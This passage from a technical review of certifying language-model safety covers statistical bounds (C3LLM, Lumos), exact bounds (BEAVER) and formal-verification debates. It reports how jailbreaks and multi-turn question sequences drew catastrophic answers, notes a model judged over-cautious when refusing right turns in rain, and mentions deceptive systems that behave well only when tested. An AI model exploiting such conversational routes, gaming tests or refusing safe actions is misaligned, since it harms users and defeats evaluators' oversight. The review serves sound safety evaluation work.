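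| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

DeepSeek-R1's lower bound of 72.1% corresponds to 42 or 43 catastrophic conversations out of 50. Jailbreaks were most effective against DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large. Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b largely resisted them but failed more often in coherent or adaptive conversations. In the chemical and biological scenarios, Claude's median was 0.1–10.6% under all four distributions, which corresponds to one catastrophic conversation in 50. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large both reached 55.4–82.1% with jailbreaks in the same scenarios. Newer models have superseded all six, so these figures shouldn't guide the choice of a model today.

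Wang and colleagues also studied why conversations drew out dangerous answers. Models often refused a question asked on its own but answered it when it was asked among others, even loosely related ones. Earlier turns also made a vague question specific, so the model gave a more dangerous answer than it would have to the question alone.

### How much do C3LLM's bounds cover?

The 72.1% is the median of 40 lower bounds, one per scenario. It is not a bound for cybercrime conversations in general, and even less for ordinary users, who don't draw questions from a pool built around a harmful request. A determined attacker wouldn't draw questions at random, and may succeed more often than the average that the certificate describes. The pool may also have skewed the comparison between models. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, which came out worst, helped generate the questions, and models may be more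 likely to answer questions they generated.

Wang and colleagues read an interval of [0.4, 0.6] as a sign that at least 40% of all possible conversations can trigger a catastrophic response, which holds only if every conversation is equally likely. Suppose one of ten conversations has probability 0.4 and the other nine share the remaining 0.6. If only the first is harmful, the probability of harm is 40%, but only 10% of the conversations are harmful. The path distributions are similarly uneven, since a question with two neighbours passes half its probability to each, and one with fifty passes a fiftieth to each. In the adaptive case, the distribution also depends on the model, so two models with the same interval have withstood the same attack procedure equally well but may have been tested on quite different conversations.

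The 95% confidence level applies to each certificate separately. Six models, 68 scenarios and four distributions make 1,632 certificates, so up to about 82 could be expected to miss the true probability. That many misses would have little effect on a median, but the single most alarming certificate is more likely than a typical one to be a miss. For all 1,632 to hold at once with 95% confidence, a simple correction would raise the upper limit for 50 clean conversations from 7% to about 20%.

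The paper compares its bounds with two other tests, one that asks the 100 questions singly and one that uses fixed five-question conversations. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound exceeded the single-question failure rate by more than five points in 157 of 160 cases. Much of that gap arises because a conversation has five chances to produce a failure. If each question had an independent 10% chance, a conversation of five would produce a failure 41% of the time. The bound exceeded the failure rate of the fixed conversations by more than five points in 22 of 160 cases for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for Claude and two for gpt-oss-120b. This comparison is demanding, because a lower bound from 50 samples is well below the observed rate, but the evidence that fixed conversations understate the risk is still much weaker than the single-question figures suggest.

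### Amazon's part

Three of C3LLM's six authors work at Amazon, which makes Nova Premier, and a research gift from Amazon supported the project. Amazon researchers also co-wrote the LLMCert-B paper. They helped formulate the problem mathematically, and a joint Amazon-Illinois research centre paid for the work, according to the University of Illinois news article *Keeping chatbots free of biases* (Adams, 2024).

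Nova Premier's good result therefore deserves closer scrutiny, although nothing in the paper suggests that anyone skewed it. The models answered questions from the same pools, the judge came from OpenAI, and Claude did slightly better than Nova on chemical and biological dangers. But Wang and colleagues attribute Nova's low risk largely to built-in guardrails that block unsafe content, whereas the LLMCert-B researchers switched off Gemini's safety filters to test the model's own training. Both choices are reasonable, but the first certifies a model together with its filters and the second certifies the model alone. A replication by people without ties to Amazon would be a better test of Nova's result than further argument.

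Amazon has since used the method itself on Nova 2, its next generation of models. The Nova 2 technical report lists C3LLM, under its earlier name QRLLM, among the benchmarks Amazon built with partners. Amazon reports "strong performance" across its safety evaluations but gives no interval, sample size or distribution for C3LLM. Without those, a reader can't tell what Amazon certified, or whether it computed certificates at all.

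### Lumos: a language for specifications

Each of these certifiers began as a separate set of scripts, and a small change to the specification could require rewriting much of the code. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed a small programming language for such specifications. A Lumos program describes how to draw one random case and judge the outcome. Lumos runs the program as many times as the user asks and computes the interval. Programs draw cases from graphs whose nodes can be questions, medical facts or objects on a road.

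The driving example tests models that take an image along with a question. To check braking in the rain, the program works as follows:

1. Choose at random whether there is a barrier ahead or the road is clear.
2. Ask a driving simulator to produce the view from the car in heavy rain.
3. Show the image to the model and ask whether the vehicle needs to stop.
4. Compare the reply with the right answer, which follows from the first step.

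No second language model has to act as judge here, which removes one source of error. The researchers certified two small open models, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, with 200 samples per specification. The intervals are for the probability of a correct answer:

| Scenario and weather | Qwen2-VL | Llava |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn, clear | 0.78–0.88 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Right turn, heavy rain | 0.03–0.10 | 0.50–0.62 |
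| Braking, clear | 0.49–0.61 | 0.19–0.30 |
| Braking, heavy rain | 0.79–0.90 | 0.58–0.71 |

Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns fell from 83.2% in clear weather to 6.0% in rain, a 
result the paper highlights, calling the responses unsafe. (The 83.2% can't come from 200 answers, though 208 out of 250 would fit. The interval for rain is nearly the same with either sample size.) But the road is always clear in this scenario, so the right answer is always "yes". A model that said "yes" to everything would get a perfect certificate, and one that advised against turning because of poor visibility would fail. "Over-cautious" seems a fairer description than "unsafe". Llava's braking result in clear weather is more worrying, because it was right less than half the time and in one case advised driving on with a barrier directly ahead.

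The interval is valid only if the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Lumos starts every run from the same program state with fresh random numbers. It can't control the simulators, judges and models that a program calls, so it requires that they keep no memory between runs and don't change their behaviour. If a cache returned the first response for all 50 prompts, 50 results without a failure would provide only as much information as one, and the correct upper limit on the failure rate would be 97.5%, not 7%. A company that updates its hosted model during a test also violates this requirement, and the tester may not notice.

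Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write Lumos programs from English descriptions. It produced correct programs for all six specifications they tried, although they had to refine the descriptions up to three times. The programs were about half as long as the equivalent Python. Shorter programs are easier to check, which matters because a mistake in the specification leads to a valid certificate for the wrong property.

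Chaudhary and colleagues cite Amazon's Nova 2 report as evidence that major companies have already adopted statistical certification. This evidence is weak because the report mentions certification only once, without numbers, and Amazon co-wrote and helped to fund the research. Lumos also accepts evidence other than one verdict per response. It can call BEAVER, a verifier that computes bounds on the probability of an acceptable response to a single prompt, and average those bounds over many prompts.

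## Can a language model's answers be bounded without sampling, and how far does such a guarantee reach?

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anyone who can read the probabilities can calculate the exact chance of a particular response without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

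*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound the probability that a model's response to one prompt is acceptable. The interval needs no confidence level because it is computed without random sampling. The team, which includes Singh, published a narrower version in December 2025 and expanded it in November 2026.

### Searching the tree of responses

The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token. BEAVER starts with the interval [0, 1] and always processes the most probable remaining sequence next. If that sequence is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of the next token. If it is complete, BEAVER passes it to the judge. An acceptable response raises the lower bound by its probability, and an unacceptable one reduces the upper bound by its own probability.

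Suppose the judge rejects any response that contains B. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.3, and the response ends immediately with probability 0.1. The response ends with probability 0.7 after A and 0.9 after B.

1. The first model call gives the three branches. The interval is still [0, 1].
2. A is the most probable, so the second call expands it. The complete response "A" has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the judge accepts it. The interval is now [0.42, 1].
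3. The third call expands B. The complete response "B" has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the judge rejects it. The interval is now [0.42, 0.73].

The gap of 0.31 consists of the empty response (0.1), longer responses that start with A (0.18) and longer ones that start with B (0.03). If the user requires an acceptable response at least 90% of the time, BEAVER can already certify the prompt as risky, because the total would be only 0.73 even if every response in the gap were acceptable. A prompt is safe once the lower bound reaches 0.9. Until BEAVER can certify a prompt as risky or safe, it is undecided.

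With this judge, BEAVER can reject the whole B branch as soon as it appears, because no later token can remove a B. This lowers the upper bound to 0.7 after one model call. The method is a form of branch and bound, with partial responses as the cases.

BEAVER stops when every unresolved sequence has a probability no higher than a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that it reaches a given tolerance in the fewest model calls possible for a verifier that expands one partial response per call. Because a sequence can only become less probable as it grows, any such verifier must expand every partial response whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

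The theorem doesn't guarantee a verdict in the fewest possible calls. In the example, a verifier that expanded B before A would reach the upper bound of 0.73 in two calls instead of three. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a narrow interval, because the tolerance limits the probability of each leftover sequence separately, and there may be many. Five hundred leftovers with a probability of 0.001 each add up to a gap of 0.5. In the paper's own toy example, BEAVER reaches a tolerance of 0.08 after eight calls, but the interval is still [0.58, 0.91], which leaves the prompt undecided at a threshold of 0.9.

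### Tests on five open-weight models

The researchers ran BEAVER on five models whose weights are public, with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used three tasks:

- **Privacy:** The prompt lists five people's email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a bankrupt company's email, and asks for a sixth person's. The judge rejects any response that contains one of 3,294 Enron addresses. It can't tell whether the model remembered an address or guessed it from the pattern of the other five.
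- **Secure code:** The model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. The judge is a set of rules that match known insecure patterns.
- **Toxicity:** The model finishes a sentence chosen to provoke toxic text. The judge is Detoxify, a small classifier.

Each request came with a system prompt designed to make the model misbehave. The researchers drew 300 such combinations per task and required an acceptable response with probability 0.9. Responses could be no longer than 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. The table gives the number of prompts that BEAVER certified as risky, certified as safe and left undecided:

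| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER left 40–54% of the secure-code prompts undecided, along with 6–44% of the toxicity prompts and up to 17% of the privacy prompts. More computation reduces the number of undecided prompts slowly. On secure code with Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance tenfold took about five times as many model calls and cut the undecided prompts from 143 to 99. At the standard settings, a prompt on these two tasks takes around two minutes, and a batch of 300 takes less than 25 minutes.

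The baseline verifier draws complete responses at random, judges each new one, and adjusts its bounds by that response's exact probability. These bounds are also sound. The paper's headline result, that BEAVER certifies "up to 7.6×" as many risky prompts, is the toxicity figure for all five models together. On secure code the ratio was 1.2. On privacy the two verifiers certified about the same number, although the baseline needed 13 times as many model calls.

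Part of BEAVER's advantage on toxicity probably comes from discarding every continuation of a toxic opening at once, while the baseline has to find them one by one. The baseline also has to give certain bounds, which ordinary sampling doesn't have to do. Sampling ten responses would take at most 320 model calls, and if three were acceptable, the 95% upper limit on the acceptable share would be 65%, far below the required 90%. BEAVER averaged 595 calls on Gemma's toxicity prompts, where over two thirds of the probability was on toxic responses. For such prompts, a statistical certificate takes fewer model calls, but it has a 5% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample, a risk BEAVER avoids.

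### From one prompt to many

Because the 300 prompts are a random sample, Wadhwa and colleagues could also compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution. Unlike in C3LLM, only the choice of prompts is random, and BEAVER bounds the full range of answers to each prompt.

With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky for each model. The lower bound is 27% for secure code, and for toxicity it ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma. The paper's introduction gives "at least 42%" for all tasks, but the results support that only for privacy. Every prompt in the distribution is an attack, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

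The upper ends of the intervals are less informative because undecided prompts count as not risky. On secure code, BEAVER certified 120 prompts as risky for Qwen2.5-14B and left 161 undecided, so the true number of risky prompts in the sample could be between 120 and 281.

The team also applied BEAVER to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and bounded the answers that could follow each chain. When a chain ended with a decision to refuse a toxic request, the answer was certifiably risky only 3–6% of the time. When the code drafted in a chain passed the security judge, the answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line, so the answer did not contradict the reasoning, but someone reading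 only the chain would still have missed the risk.

### A bound from one side

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree for harmful responses only. The method first compares the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses. The search then favours partial responses that are probable and produce internal activity similar to that of the harmful examples. If this similarity is a poor guide to harm, the bound gets weaker but stays sound, because it sums the exact probabilities of only those responses that the judge has rejected.

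They designed the method for harmful responses so rare that sampling misses them. In one test they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Sampling found no harmful response and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. The guided search proved a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. The model can therefore produce a harmful answer, but the true probability could be anywhere from that lower bound to several percent. The search also returns the harmful responses it finds, which developers could use for further training.

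Wadhwa and colleagues stress that a one-sided bound can show that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. They wrote their own faster implementation of the method and ran it on 50 prompts per task with two models, allowing it as many model calls as BEAVER had used on each prompt. On the secure-code task, it certified 12 prompts as risky with one model and 13 with the other, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. On the toxicity task, it certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47.

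That comparison favours the kind of question BEAVER addresses. A prompt counted as risky if more than 10% of responses were bad, while Nazeri and colleagues were looking for responses thousands of times rarer. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would leave most of those rare responses unexamined. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend their method to distributions of prompts.

### Where BEAVER's guarantee stops

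BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on models they can reach only through a company's online service. The company could run it internally.

Long responses are a more fundamental problem. Suppose a model gives each token of its most likely response a probability of 0.9. A 32-token response then has a probability of about 3%. For a 300-token response, the probability is about 2 in 100 trillion, and BEAVER would stop following it after 66 tokens at a tolerance of 0.001. Thirty-two tokens are around 25 words, which is enough for a line of code but not for most of what people ask chatbots to write.

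The judge must always give the same verdict on the same response. A language model can serve as the judge if it meets this requirement, but as with LLMCert-B, the judge's mistakes carry over into the bounds.

The main results are also for temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Many services use a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens, and the certificates don't apply at that setting. A developer can verify the model at the lower temperature directly, which is usually easier. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, a setting that favoured likely tokens more strongly reduced the number of undecided prompts from 144 to 9 and needed about a quarter of the model calls.

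Rounding affects BEAVER, as it did DeepPoly. Two identical runs gave different verdicts for three to six prompts out of 300 because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. The bounds are exact for the probabilities BEAVER received, but those may differ slightly from the ones used to generate the next user's answer.

### Singh's case for formal methods

Singh has argued in two talks that work like this refutes the common view that formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems) are too rigid, complex or unscalable for the most advanced AI. The talks were *Formal Methods for the Era of LLMs* in 2025 and *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a keynote in June 2026. In both abstracts, he promises "stronger generalization guarantees" than benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

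The claim holds for unseen prompts from a certificate's stated distribution, but a determined red team deliberately looks for failures and may find one that a random draw would almost never produce. The word "frontier" also fits C3LLM's evidence better than BEAVER's. C3LLM tested leading commercial models of 2025, while BEAVER tested open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, which are far behind today's best.

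Both talks also cover guiding a model while it generates text. The group's SynCode tool uses a formal grammar to keep output well formed, and IterGen lets generation backtrack when the text breaks a rule. The 2026 keynote also describes agents that provably satisfy formal constraints, including some on privacy and misalignment. Such controls can prevent a bad output rather than measure its probability, but Wadhwa and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them.

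### Proofs about regions of inputs

Researchers have continued to improve DeepPoly-style proofs. Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools in the 2026 verification competition, with 24 sets of problems in the main track. The previous year's competition had eight teams and 16 sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

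α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track and gave one answer that the organizers counted as wrong. Huan Zhang's team had already won four years in a row by 2024, as Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported. Singh isn't on the competition team, though Zhang and Singh are both authors of the 2025 monograph on abstract interpretation. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months by having Claude write the code. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organizers list no wrong answers for it, compared with 94 for the fourth-placed tool.

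These results leave much of the problem unsolved. One new set of test problems uses image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. The most accurate one for small colour photographs labels 85% of them correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60% against pixel changes of up to 2/255. It certified 66% for a narrower network that was slightly less accurate. Across six such networks, 5% of 60,000 attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds.

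The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. BEAVER has handled a model 500 times that size, but only because it runs the model on one exact prompt at a time and doesn't have to analyze what happens inside it for infinitely many inputs. Proofs about regions of inputs are still at an early stage for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, for tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. Its bounds needed a safety factor of 2, chosen by experiment, to eliminate false certificates in the tests. At one perturbation size, this factor reduced the share of certified cases from 54% to 40%. The factor may fail on untested examples, so the method isn't sound in the way DeepPoly is.

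### Proofs about the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for much more than either approach offers. They propose that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof for all inputs or a sound upper limit on the probability of harm.

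BEAVER resembles the third part in that it provides a sound bound on a probability, but its specification concerns only the text of a response. For the secure-code task, BEAVER bounds the chance that the next line matches a known insecure pattern. Guaranteed safe AI would require bounding the chance that someone runs the program and an attacker gets in. That chance depends on the rest of the program, the network it runs on and the attacker.

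Dalrymple and colleagues also object to relying on tests, and their objection applies to statistical certificates. Inputs in actual use may differ from those in the test, and a deceptive system might recognize the test and behave well only during it. Singh's group states its distributions, so a reader can see what a certificate assumes, but the assumption may still be false.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that proofs about biological harm would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of human RNA does. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for AI safety work. Even sympathizers have become less ambitious. In late 2025 the newsletter "Progress in GSAI" (for guaranteed safe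 AI) became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* Its writer found the original proposal "very scifi", saw more value in easier, less controversial work on security, and thought "guarantee" seemed the wrong word for one imperfect layer of defence among several.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues from the theory of computation that no verifier for sufficiently general AI can be sound, complete and fast enough to use. BEAVER shows a small version of this trade-off. With a limit on response length and a tolerance of zero, it would settle every prompt exactly, but there would be far too many sequences to examine in practice. With a practical tolerance, it finishes but leaves up to half the prompts undecided. The article also argues that no algorithm can carry a certificate forward through every change a general system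 makes to itself. IVAN avoids that difficulty by recomputing its bounds after each update, but someone has to run it each time.

Such results rule out a procedure that works for every system, but someone may still prove a particular system safe. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) makes this point and lists four conditions under which a proof would protect the deployed system. One is that the verifier is sound, which the group's ProveSound tool can help establish for verifiers like DeepPoly. Another is that the mathematical definition of safety captures what people mean by the word. In BEAVER, that definition comes from whoever supplies the judge.
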